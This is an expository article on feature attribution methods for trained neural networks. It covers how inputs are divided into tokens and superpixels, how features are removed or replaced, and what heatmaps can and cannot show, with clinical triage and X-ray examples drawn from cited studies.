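# Feature attributions for trained neural networks: what highlighted tokens and image regions can and cannot tell users

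## What a feature attribution is and which questions users bring to it

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score meant to measure how much that part contributed to one output of a trained machine-learning model. Users usually see these scores as colours over the input, such as red over a patch of an X-ray or green behind a few words of a clinical note. Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions or billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read as reasons for the output.

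Training sets those parameters. After that, the network is a fixed function that turns an input into a score. A chest X-ray classifier, for example, takes a grid of pixel brightnesses and returns a number between 0 and 1 for a finding such as pneumonia. An emergency triage model reads a nurse's arrival note, perhaps "girl, 4, fever two days, breathing fast, drinking well", and returns a score for each of five levels of urgency. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a real triage model, a language model fine-tuned to assign levels on the Emergency Severity Index. Telling level 2 from level 3 is among the hard cases.

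Attributions are post-hoc explanations, which means they are computed after training, for a model that was not designed to explain itself. They assign scores to features. In text, the smallest feature is usually a token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as one unit, so "unresponsive" may count as two or three features. In an image, a feature can be a single pixel. Because one pixel means little to a radiologist, many methods instead score superpixels, which are groups of pixels, usually adjacent and similar in colour, that are each treated as one feature. An attribution displayed as colour over the image or text is called a heatmap or saliency map.

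Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let F be the network, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the input, and x′ a baseline, an input representing the absence of whatever the features contain. For images, they suggest a black picture. An attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. Many methods also satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores aᵢ sum to F(x) − F(x′). If the pneumonia score is 0.9 for the X-ray and 0.1 for the black image, the pixel scores from such a method sum to 0.8.

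The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and completeness does not settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method credits the whole rise to the first number, because that number sets the minimum. A method based on Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features could be added, credits each number with one half. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and they concede that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". Nine years later, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of explainability research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, still found no formal gold-standard definition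 of a feature-based explanation.

### Where the methods came from

The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how the classifier's output changed, a method now called occlusion. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked pixels by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in a pixel. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels while keeping the total constant. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple surrogate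 model around one input. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) published Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients between the baseline and the input. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) unified six earlier methods and proposed SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

Attribution is one of several kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to the input that would alter the output. Concept-based methods describe a model's behaviour in terms of higher-level features that people recognise, such as stripes or wheels. Mechanistic interpretability studies the circuits inside the network that carry out a computation. Interpretable models need no separate explanation because they are simple enough for a person to read. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but note that nobody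 knows how to build a large language model in that form.

### From the input to a conclusion

Computing an attribution requires dividing the input into features, deciding what the absence of a feature means, scoring the features and displaying the scores. A reader then interprets the display. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that much of the variety among methods comes from such decisions. They described 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, by how each one removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises a feature's influence. For LIME on images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats the division into superpixels as a separate, earlier step because it determines which regions can receive a score.

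In the triage note, "breathing fast" could be one feature or two. If it is two, removing either one may destroy the phrase's meaning. Deleting the whole phrase changes the note's length and grammar, and a placeholder may not have appeared in the model's training data. Removing parts of an image can cause similar problems, and they can be severe. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions while leaving the tumour visible changes the label to "healthy". Scores computed from such outputs partly measure the model's response to black patches.

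Displaying an attribution can lose information too. Bach and colleagues give evidence for a class a positive score and evidence against it a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a flu diagnosis, showing "sneeze" and "headache" in green and "no fatigue", which counts against flu, in red. Simonyan and colleagues colour a pixel by the size of its gradient and discard the sign. Users who want to know the direction of a contribution can't get it from a heatmap of magnitudes alone. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) interviewed 26 people who regularly worked with explanation methods, 14 of them doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers concerned with financial decisions such as loans. Twenty-one said they look at direction, for instance whether salary counts towards approval of a loan.

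### Five questions

What doctors, lenders, auditors and affected people want from an attribution falls under five questions.

1. Which parts of this input affected this output?
2. What would happen to the output if a part changed?
3. Does the model rely on something it should not?
4. Should I rely on this output?
5. What does the explanation show about the world, for instance about the disease?

Feature attribution methods are meant to measure how parts of an input influence one output. In a 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers of limb X-rays saw a saliency map beside the model's abnormality score so they could judge whether the score related to the appropriate area of the image.

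A loan applicant who has been turned down needs to know which change she could make and how large it would have to be. Attribution scores don't generally provide this, because a feature's contribution and the effect of changing it are different quantities. Suppose that a loan model's score climbs from 0 to 1 as salary rises to some level and stays flat above it. For an applicant well above that level, salary contributed the full score relative to a baseline of no salary, yet a raise would change nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable network of this shape, whose output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, where the gradient is zero. Scores can show the effect of a change if that change has been tried. For example, Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a Pomeranian in a photograph that also contained a ball, and the most probable label became "tennis ball".

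Whether a model relies on something improper is a question about its behaviour over many inputs. Engineers call such reliance a shortcut when the pattern merely happens to predict the label in the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the label. A model can use the ID number to score well on test data with the same flaw, then fail in use. A single explanation that lists the ID number would expose the problem, but its absence from one explanation would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed showing users several representative cases. Researchers call an explanation of one output local and an account of the model's overall behaviour global. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* (Brown, Marostica and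 colleagues, 2026) offers emergency staff both.

A clinician at the bedside has to decide whether to act on a particular output, and developers have long hoped that highlighting would help. *Deep Attention Model for Triage of Emergency Department Patients* (2018) displayed weights over the words of patients' complaints so that staff could see what had gone into a prediction and catch errors. Staff can do this only if they know what a sound basis for a prediction looks like. Highlighting is also not enough on its own. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that a successful explanation requires an accurate model, an explanation method that is true to the model, and a user who understands the result. An attribution can correctly show that the model relied on "breathing fast" even when the model chose the wrong level of urgency.

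Using an attribution to draw conclusions about the world takes the reader furthest from the network's computation. Lundberg and Lee list understanding of the process being modelled among the benefits of interpretation, and it is easy to mistake a fact about the model for a fact about that process. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021), a network predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will die in intensive care. For one patient who did die, the attribution marks "unresponsive" and "intubated" in green, meaning that they pushed the prediction towards death. Clinicians would not conclude that intubation causes death, because they know that doctors intubate people who are already gravely ill. Readers have no such knowledge to guide them when the highlight falls on an unfamiliar laboratory value or a faint texture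 in a scan. Even a correct highlight may add nothing medically useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that marks a breast lesion the radiologist had already found, without identifying any risk factor or helping to decide what to do next.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness or its plausibility. Faithfulness is how well it agrees with the model's behaviour under a stated test, and plausibility is how right it looks to people. Suppose a heatmap highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of a chest X-ray. It would look wrong to a radiologist, but if the model does depend on the marker, the heatmap is faithful and the radiologist has learned something important about the model. A heatmap centred on the diseased lung would look more plausible but may misdescribe the same model.

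Published evaluations often measure plausibility. In the 2026 chest X-ray paper *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for images that the model had classified correctly. They gave a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, found at least partial focus on the lungs or chest in 93%, and noticed attention to image artifacts in 9%. The maps therefore mostly highlight regions where a clinician would look. The ratings do not show whether changing those regions would change the output, and the review excluded the model's errors. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects each feature's influence on the output. Its survey asked 37 practitioners whether the scores matched their own understanding, but such agreement cannot establish how much each feature influenced the output.

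Plausibility is useful, but secondary to faithfulness. The 2026 study *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* suggests that explanations may help clinicians evaluate whether a model's behaviour makes clinical sense. They can do so only if the explanation is faithful; otherwise the clinician is evaluating the explanation method. Faithfulness also does not identify a single correct explanation. Bove and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method may pass one faithfulness test and fail another.

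### How researchers and practitioners use attributions now

Heatmaps are the usual form of explanation in medical imaging. A systematic review cited in the 2026 study *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* found that visual methods remain dominant in diagnostic radiology. Moshkovitz and colleagues report two surveys of explainability research as a whole. In the first, a language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A manual check of 25 answers found 88% agreement. About 18% of the papers dealt primarily with feature attribution or saliency maps, compared with 31% for concept-based explanations and 19% for mechanistic interpretability. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a user study.

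The second survey had 43 participants, both researchers and practitioners, and its analysis excludes nine who had used only interpretable models. Of the remaining 34, 70.6% had used feature attribution in the project they described, more than twice the share for any other kind of post-hoc explanation, and together they named 16 techniques. In practice, the aims of these 34 went well beyond learning how parts of an input influence one output. 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in datasets, the same share wanted to enhance trust, 52.9% wanted to debug and improve the model, and 8.8% wanted to comply with regulations.

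The survey's figures on choosing, checking and benefiting from a method cover every kind of explanation, so they describe attribution only indirectly. Respondents chose methods for ease of implementation or good documentation (52.9%), popularity (47.1%) and rigorous research backing (29.4%). While 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, 44.1% also said that explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and another 32.4% reported moderate help. This satisfaction is weak evidence that the scores were correct, because people can benefit from a tool they cannot verify, for example when a strange heatmap prompts them to look at the data again. The sample is also small and self-selected, and 70.6% of it came from academia. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that in earlier research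 practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

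## Dividing the input: tokens, words and superpixels

The way an input is divided limits what its scores can show. If a tumour and the healthy tissue beside it form one feature, the scores cannot distinguish their contributions.

### How algorithms cut up an image

LIME, which fits its linear surrogate to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs, divides images with the Quickshift algorithm by default. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that Quickshift treats each pixel as a point in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions for colour and two for position. It groups the pixels around each peak in density into one superpixel. On the photographs they tested, it produced an average of about 60 superpixels per image. SLIC, another common choice, works in the same space but uses k-means clustering. It starts from a chosen number of centres,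 assigns each pixel to a nearby centre, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels and repeats. Its superpixels are more compact than Quickshift's.

Neither algorithm uses information about what the picture shows or about the model. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, list cases where the resulting superpixels are poor, including objects partly hidden behind others, noisy images and patterns such as zebra stripes. X-rays are hard because organs may differ only slightly in brightness, so one superpixel can contain parts of two. Noise can also move the boundaries, so two nearly identical scans may be divided into different superpixels. Their tool therefore lets a user outline a region, such as a skin lesion, and then divides the inside and the outside separately, so that no superpixel crosses the outline. Outlining takes the user's time, and anything the user did not think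 to outline is still divided automatically.

### How text is cut

Text seems to come already divided, but a model's tokens are often not units of meaning. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, uses an emergency note containing "BP 68/40 mmHg", a dangerously low blood pressure. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, often split "68/40" into several pieces. One might produce three tokens:

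`68` `/` `40`

Another tokenizer might split "68/40" into five tokens, one for each character. If the tokens are "68", "/" and "40", a single measurement receives three scores. A method that removes only the last token leaves the model with "68/", which is not a blood pressure. Removing the first two leaves "40", which could be an age or a pulse.

Delaunay scored whole words instead, because people reason about words and because the models in the study had three incompatible vocabularies. In a check with one model family's tokenizer, word-level attributions scored within 0.03 of token-level ones, so little was lost. Whole words don't entirely remove the problem, because splitting the note at its spaces still separates "68/40" from "BP", the label that identifies it as a blood pressure.

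LIME for text also treats all occurrences of a word in a document as one feature, as *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes. If "good" appears ten times, LIME deletes all ten or none. In a triage note that reads "chest pain since this morning, no abdominal pain", the word "pain" gets a single score, although the patient reports one pain and denies the other. The score cannot show which occurrence affected the output.

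Sentences are easier to read, and removing one leaves the grammar of the others intact. But scoring whole sentences loses detail, because a sentence that contains one alarming finding and four routine ones gets a single score for all five.

### The same model with different boundaries

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out exactly how superpixel boundaries change LIME's scores for a very simple model, a shape detector for greyscale images. The detector outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. LIME keeps each superpixel visible with probability one half and, in this version, paints the others black.

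Suppose that the image contains the shape and that the shape falls across p superpixels. The detector then outputs 1 only when all p are visible. LIME normally gives more weight to masked images that are closer to the original. When those weights are nearly equal, the coefficient of superpixel j is approximately

βⱼ = 2 × (mean output when j is visible − mean output overall).

All p superpixels are visible in 1/2ᵖ of the masked images. Among the images where superpixel j is visible, the other p − 1 are also visible in 1/2ᵖ⁻¹. The coefficient is therefore 2 × (1/2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1/2ᵖ) = 1/2ᵖ⁻¹.

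| Superpixels crossed (p) | Mean output when j is visible | Mean output overall | Coefficient of each | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The model, the image and the shape are the same in every row. Experiments on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 masked images per run, matched the predicted values. The drop from 1 to 1/2 occurs even if only a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel. With four superpixels, the sum of the coefficients also shrinks, to only half of the detector's rise from 0 to 1.

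The division into superpixels can reverse the ranking of image regions. Garreau and Mardaoui also prove that LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. An X-ray model might add 0.7 to its output when it detects a large opacity in the lung and 0.3 when it detects a hospital's marker. If the opacity falls across four superpixels and the marker fits inside one, each part of the opacity gets 0.7/8, or about 0.09, while the marker gets 0.3 and ranks first. If the opacity also fits inside one superpixel, it gets 0.7 and ranks above the marker.

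The distortion occurs because the detector needs the whole shape. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, doesn't have this problem. If the replacement colour is fixed, each superpixel's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions, so splitting a superpixel divides its score among the parts without changing the total. Neural networks are not linear, and a heatmap does not show how strongly a network's response to one region depends on the others.

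### Superpixels on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tested how the division affects LIME's explanations of a trained network. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on all 16 categories of RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans. They then explained its outputs for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused. They varied only LIME's method of dividing the image. Besides Quickshift and SLIC, they tried boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around pieces of text, a four-by-four grid of rectangles, and combinations of boxes and grids.

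LIME chooses its masks at random, so two runs on the same page can rank the regions differently. The researchers measured agreement between runs with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. They also measured surrogate fit, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the linear surrogate reproduced.

| Division | Agreement between runs | Surrogate fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
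| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The study attributes the advantage of text boxes partly to their match with the structure of a page. The grid complicates that explanation, because it ignores the text and still had the highest agreement between runs. The number of regions seems to matter at least as much. When the researchers kept the text boxes and filled the space between them with grid cells, agreement fell from 0.84 with a 4 × 4 grid to 0.76 with 10 × 10 and 0.62 with 30 × 10. Agreement between runs also does not show whether the ranking is right, and the poor fit of the surrogate is a reason for caution. Even with text boxes, the linear model missed nearly half of the variation.

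The results are also sensitive to which regions are included. The researchers restored the regions of a masked page from most to least important and measured how quickly the network's confidence returned, on a scale where higher is better. With only the text boxes as regions, the score was 0.76. Adding the entire background as one extra region cut it to 0.18, although the surrogate fit rose slightly, to 0.57.

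Many RVL-CDIP documents carry identification codes specific to their category. These codes are a known shortcut, since earlier work found that obscuring them substantially lowers classifiers' accuracy. In a manual check of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region on 15. On those same 15 pages, LIME with SLIC placed it among the top five regions only 5 times. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so an analyst looking at the top few superpixels would have missed it. The researchers attribute this to the codes' small size, which leads SLIC to merge them with the surrounding background and dilute their scores.

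The sample is small, and the text-box method had picked out the 15 pages, which favours that method in the comparison. The comparison still shows that the same procedure, applied to the same network and page, can rank a suspicious feature first or far down the list, depending on how the page is divided.

### How many parts a budget of queries can rank

Smaller regions would isolate a code better, but each new region is another quantity to estimate from the same number of queries, where a query is one run of the model on a masked input. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, use information theory to ask how far this can go. Suppose that k of d features are relevant and that every set of k is equally likely beforehand. Identifying the right set then takes

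log₂ (d choose k) bits,

where "d choose k" is the number of possible sets. Each query supplies only a limited amount of information about the answer. In their linear model with random noise, a query supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S is the variance that the features cause in the output and N is the variance of the noise. They prove that if the required bits per query exceed what a query can supply, the probability of naming a wrong set approaches 1 as the task and the number of queries grow together. No choice of masks and no cleverer fitting method can prevent this. For a fixed budget there is thus a critical resolution, a number of features beyond which reliable identification is impossible.

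They illustrate the limit with 800 queries on one photograph, divided into either about 60 superpixels or about 10,000 pixels. If 5 of the 60 superpixels matter, there are 5,461,512 possible sets, and finding the right one takes about 22 bits, or 0.03 bits per query. The same share of the image is about 833 of the 10,000 pixels. If any set of pixels is possible, finding the right one takes roughly 4,100 bits, or more than 5 bits per query. If S is 15 times N, a query supplies at most 2 bits, which is ample for finding the superpixels but far too little for finding the pixels. In the example, the superpixel heatmap picked out the astronaut's face, which determined the output, and the pixel heatmap did not.

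A second experiment used 300 queries and varied the number of superpixels. The recovered map correlated well with the true one when there were far fewer than 150 superpixels, but the correlation collapsed as the number approached 300. This would be expected even without information theory, because a linear fit with as many unknowns as measurements is unreliable. The "model" was also artificial. It added up the brightness of the face and included random noise, exactly as in the theory.

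The key assumption in Karakaya and Ercetin's theory is that the surrogate's misfit, the gap between what the network outputs and what any linear surrogate can reproduce, is random Gaussian noise. In a real network the gap is not random, since the same mask always produces the same gap, and it may follow a pattern that a better method could use. They say that treating the gap as noise gives a lower bound on the information a query can carry. A proof of impossibility needs an upper bound, so the limit holds for their noisy linear model but not necessarily for a neural network.

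It also concerns exact identification, so a heatmap that marks 830 of the right 833 pixels counts as a failure, even though it might be accurate enough for a radiologist. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee success with existing methods. In a test with 12 features, 2 of them relevant, an exhaustive search succeeded with close to the theoretical minimum number of queries, but the kinds of regression used by LIME and by KernelSHAP, a masking-based form of SHAP, needed more.

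Garreau and Mardaoui prove how many queries are enough for LIME's coefficients to settle close to fixed values. This number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, so doubling the superpixels raises it more than 128-fold. Fewer queries may well be enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover LIME's default of 1,000. For text, Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that splitting words into more tokens should cause the same difficulty, but they do not test this.

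### Whether the parts mean anything to experts

A 4 × 4 grid can give stable scores for regions that no reader would recognise as things. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, tested whether automatic divisions produce groups of pixels or words that specialists use. They worked with experts in cosmology, psychology and medicine on six datasets:

- In maps of the distribution of matter in the universe, the expert features are voids and clusters.
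- In simulated telescope recordings of supernovae and other changing objects, they are stretches of time in which brightness at one wavelength changes linearly.
- In Wikipedia editors' messages in four languages, they are categories of polite and rude words.
- In Reddit comments, they are words that express related emotions.
- In chest X-rays, they are anatomical structures such as the heart and the left lung.
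- In images from gallbladder surgery, they are organs and other structures that surgeons use to decide where it is safe to cut.

The benchmark's measure, FIXScore, gives each proposed group an alignment value between 0 and 1. For the two medical datasets, this is the group's best overlap with any expert region, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A superpixel of 1,000 pixels wholly inside a lung of 4,000 gets 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The measure thus penalises fragments of an organ as well as groups that straddle two organs. Each pixel then receives the average value of the groups that contain it, or 0 if there are none, and FIXScore is the average over all pixels. For the other four datasets, a formula designed with the experts replaces the overlap.

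| Division | Gallbladder surgery | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Equal patches | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Quickshift | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Watershed | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Segment Anything | 0.36 | 0.32 |

Watershed is a classic segmentation algorithm, and Segment Anything is a large neural network trained to outline objects. Both score far below 1 on these datasets, as do Quickshift and plain patches. On the surgery images, all four also score lower than a single group containing the whole picture. That group is useless for attribution because it doesn't separate one part of the picture from another. Its score is the share of the picture that the largest expert region fills, 46% on average. The benchmark therefore measures overlap with expert regions, but an explanation needs more than that. The chest X-ray figures are also open to doubt because another neural network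 drew the anatomical regions used as the reference.

On the cosmological maps, the standard segmentations scored between 0.55 and 0.56, practically the same as random groups. On the politeness data, single words scored 0.69, phrases 0.64 and sentences 0.61, with random groups at 0.65. The formula for this dataset favors single words, so their higher score doesn't show that experts prefer them. It averages the similarity of a group's words to each category of polite or rude words and keeps the highest average. Single words are each matched to their own best category, but all the words in a sentence are matched to the same one, so cutting a sentence into words can never lower the score.

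*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to explanations that language models write in prose. It dropped the chest X-rays and added two clinical tasks, predicting cardiac arrest and sepsis, for a total of seven datasets. Ten experts reviewed criteria that a language model had drafted from the literature, and left about 90% of them unchanged. One criterion for sepsis is that age over 65 makes rapid deterioration more likely. Another language model splits each explanation into separate claims, discards those with no basis in the input and compares the rest with the criteria. Each claim scores 1, 0.5 or 0, with discarded claims counting as 0, and the explanation's score is the average.

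The researchers tested six models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with four styles of prompt. Average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.92 for emotion but only from 0.30 to 0.56 for sepsis. More elaborate prompts did not reliably help, and more accurate models did not consistently write explanations closer to the experts' criteria. The experts largely agreed with the automatic labels in the 10 to 20 examples they reviewed per task, although the medical tasks first needed extra rounds of adjustment.

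These explanations are not attributions, because they assign no score to any part of the input. Like a good division of an image, they use units that a specialist recognises, such as a raised heart rate instead of a string of digits. T-FIX measures a form of plausibility, not whether the model used the evidence an explanation cites.

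## Removing a feature: masks, baselines and unfamiliar inputs

Once an input is divided into parts, a method can compare the model's output with and without a given part. Most networks, however, cannot run with part of the input missing. A classifier built for images of 224 × 224 pixels needs a value at each of the 50,176 positions, so a method that removes the heart from an image has to put something in its place. The network responds to the replacement as it would to any other content. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that this creates an ambiguity, because the replacement must itself be a possible input value and can therefore coincide with real data. On a chest X-ray, air appears black, so a black patch over a white opacity may count as evidence of a clear lung. In a patient's record, a zero used as a placeholder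 for the number of previous admissions would mean that the patient had none.

### Filling the hole in an image

By default, LIME removes a superpixel by replacing it with its own mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that an important superpixel can therefore score near zero. For example, if an opacity on an X-ray is uniformly white, its mean colour is the same white, so the replacement changes almost nothing and LIME never tests the model without the opacity.

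A baseline of one fixed colour, such as black, causes a different problem. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels always get zero. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose dark pixels very probably help the model to recognise it. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) instead averages over many baseline images drawn from a dataset, so that no pixel value is automatically treated as unimportant.

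Blurring keeps colours and rough shapes, which may be enough for a classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, measured how much evidence different substitutes leave behind. They used a segmentation network to outline the birds in 1,000 photographs, filled each outline in four ways and ran a standard classifier on the results.

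| Content of the bird's outline | Photographs still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 92.3% |
| Blurred bird | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated infill | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The grey silhouette still has the shape of a bird, which helps to explain the 13.3%. A lower figure does not always mean a cleaner removal. Noise had the lowest figure, but a patch of noise is so unlike a photograph that it may disrupt the classifier as well as hide the bird.

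With generated infill, a second neural network trained to complete images replaces the removed region with content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen use a photograph that the classifier labels "freight car" with probability 0.832 to show why this can help. A grey patch over part of the car lowers the probability to 0.391. Greying out areas of the background lowers it to 0.003, although the car is still there. On these figures alone, the background would seem to matter more than the car. With infill, the drops were often smaller, and they were large only when the whole car disappeared. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue, which is close to what a radiologist would mean by "without the lesion".

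The quality of infill depends on the second network. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird and had the same network generate the background, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. Even a convincing picture reflects that network's training, so a change in the classifier's output may be partly a response to the new content. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to find out what determines how a model describes those scenes. It checked for this problem by regenerating every image with a different type of infill network, and its main findings held. Few heatmap users will have two suitable infill networks, especially for medical scans.

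In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for a baseline: it should remove information, and the image should remain familiar to the model. They measured information removal by the fall in the network's raw class scores, and familiarity by the distance to the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. None of the baselines they tested met both requirements. Those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. The network also confidently assigned classes to most images made up entirely of baseline, so an image that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence for a class as far as the model is concerned. They propose instead an image optimised until the network's final layer receives only zeros. This gave a better compromise, but the image looks very different from one network to another.

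### Removing a word

Words are easier to remove, but the remaining text may mean something else. Deleting "no" from "no abdominal pain" produces a note that reports the symptom the patient denied. The change in the urgency score then measures the effect of adding a symptom. Deletion also moves every later word to an earlier position, and language models use word position.

Replacing a word with a special mask token keeps the other words in their positions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains the drawback with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word produces an input that never occurred in the sentiment training. The output for it depends largely on the network's starting parameters and on other settings, such as the random seed,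 that have nothing to do with sentiment. Suppose that classifiers from two training runs both score "excellent" at 0.95, but one scores the mask at 0.5 and the other at 0.8. The word's contribution, calculated as the difference between the two scores, is 0.45 for the first classifier and 0.15 for the second.

Hase and colleagues compared deletion and mask tokens with three other techniques: setting the numbers that represent a token to zero, blocking the network's attention to it, and averaging the outputs over possible replacement words. Some of these techniques gave the model more familiar inputs than others, but training it on masked text helped much more than the choice of technique.

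### Marginal and conditional replacement

Averaging over replacements avoids a single arbitrary value, but the replacements have to come from some distribution. Suppose a triage model uses a patient's age and weight, and a method removes the weight of a four-year-old. Marginal replacement draws weights from all patients, so some test cases are four-year-olds who weigh 90 kg. Conditional replacement draws weights only from patients of that age.

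Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the options as different definitions of v(S), the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. Here x is the input, x′ a fixed baseline, X a random input from the data, and "rest" the features outside S:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest)
- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

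When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions agree. When features are correlated, they can credit different ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with two binary features that are always equal and a model that uses only the first. Imagine two boxes on a form, "fever" and "raised temperature", that nurses always tick together, for half of all patients. The model outputs 1 if the fever box is ticked and ignores the other box. For a patient with both boxes ticked, the values are:

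| Known boxes | Conditional output | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fever | 1 | 1 |
| Raised temperature | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value averages a box's contribution over the two orders in which the boxes can be revealed. Under conditional replacement, the temperature box adds 1/2 if it comes first, because it shows that the fever box is ticked too. If it comes second, it adds nothing. It therefore scores 1/4, as does the fever box. Under marginal replacement, the fever box scores 1/2 and the temperature box scores 0.

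Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement is right for explaining a model. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among fever, thermometers and nurses, so one finds an input's effect by setting it while leaving the other inputs unaffected. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an easier-to-compute approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the better definition, and argue that researchers who tried to bring it closer to conditional replacement made the scores worse.

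The argument for conditional replacement is that marginal replacement can create implausible patients, such as the 90 kg four-year-olds, for whom the model has no training data. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues that a model's outputs for implausible combinations have little practical relevance. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots an example with two correlated features, in which many of the points where marginal replacement evaluates the model lie well outside the training data. This is harmless in the fever example, because the model ignores the second box, but it can matter a great deal for a neural network that combines age and weight in a complicated way.

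Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model on health-survey data to predict death within five years, without giving it body mass index (BMI). Conditional scores still credited BMI because it correlates with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. This might hint to an auditor that a model can reconstruct a sensitive attribute from other features, although an ordinary correlation analysis could reveal the same thing. But the auditor would be wrong to conclude from the score that the model received BMI as an input.

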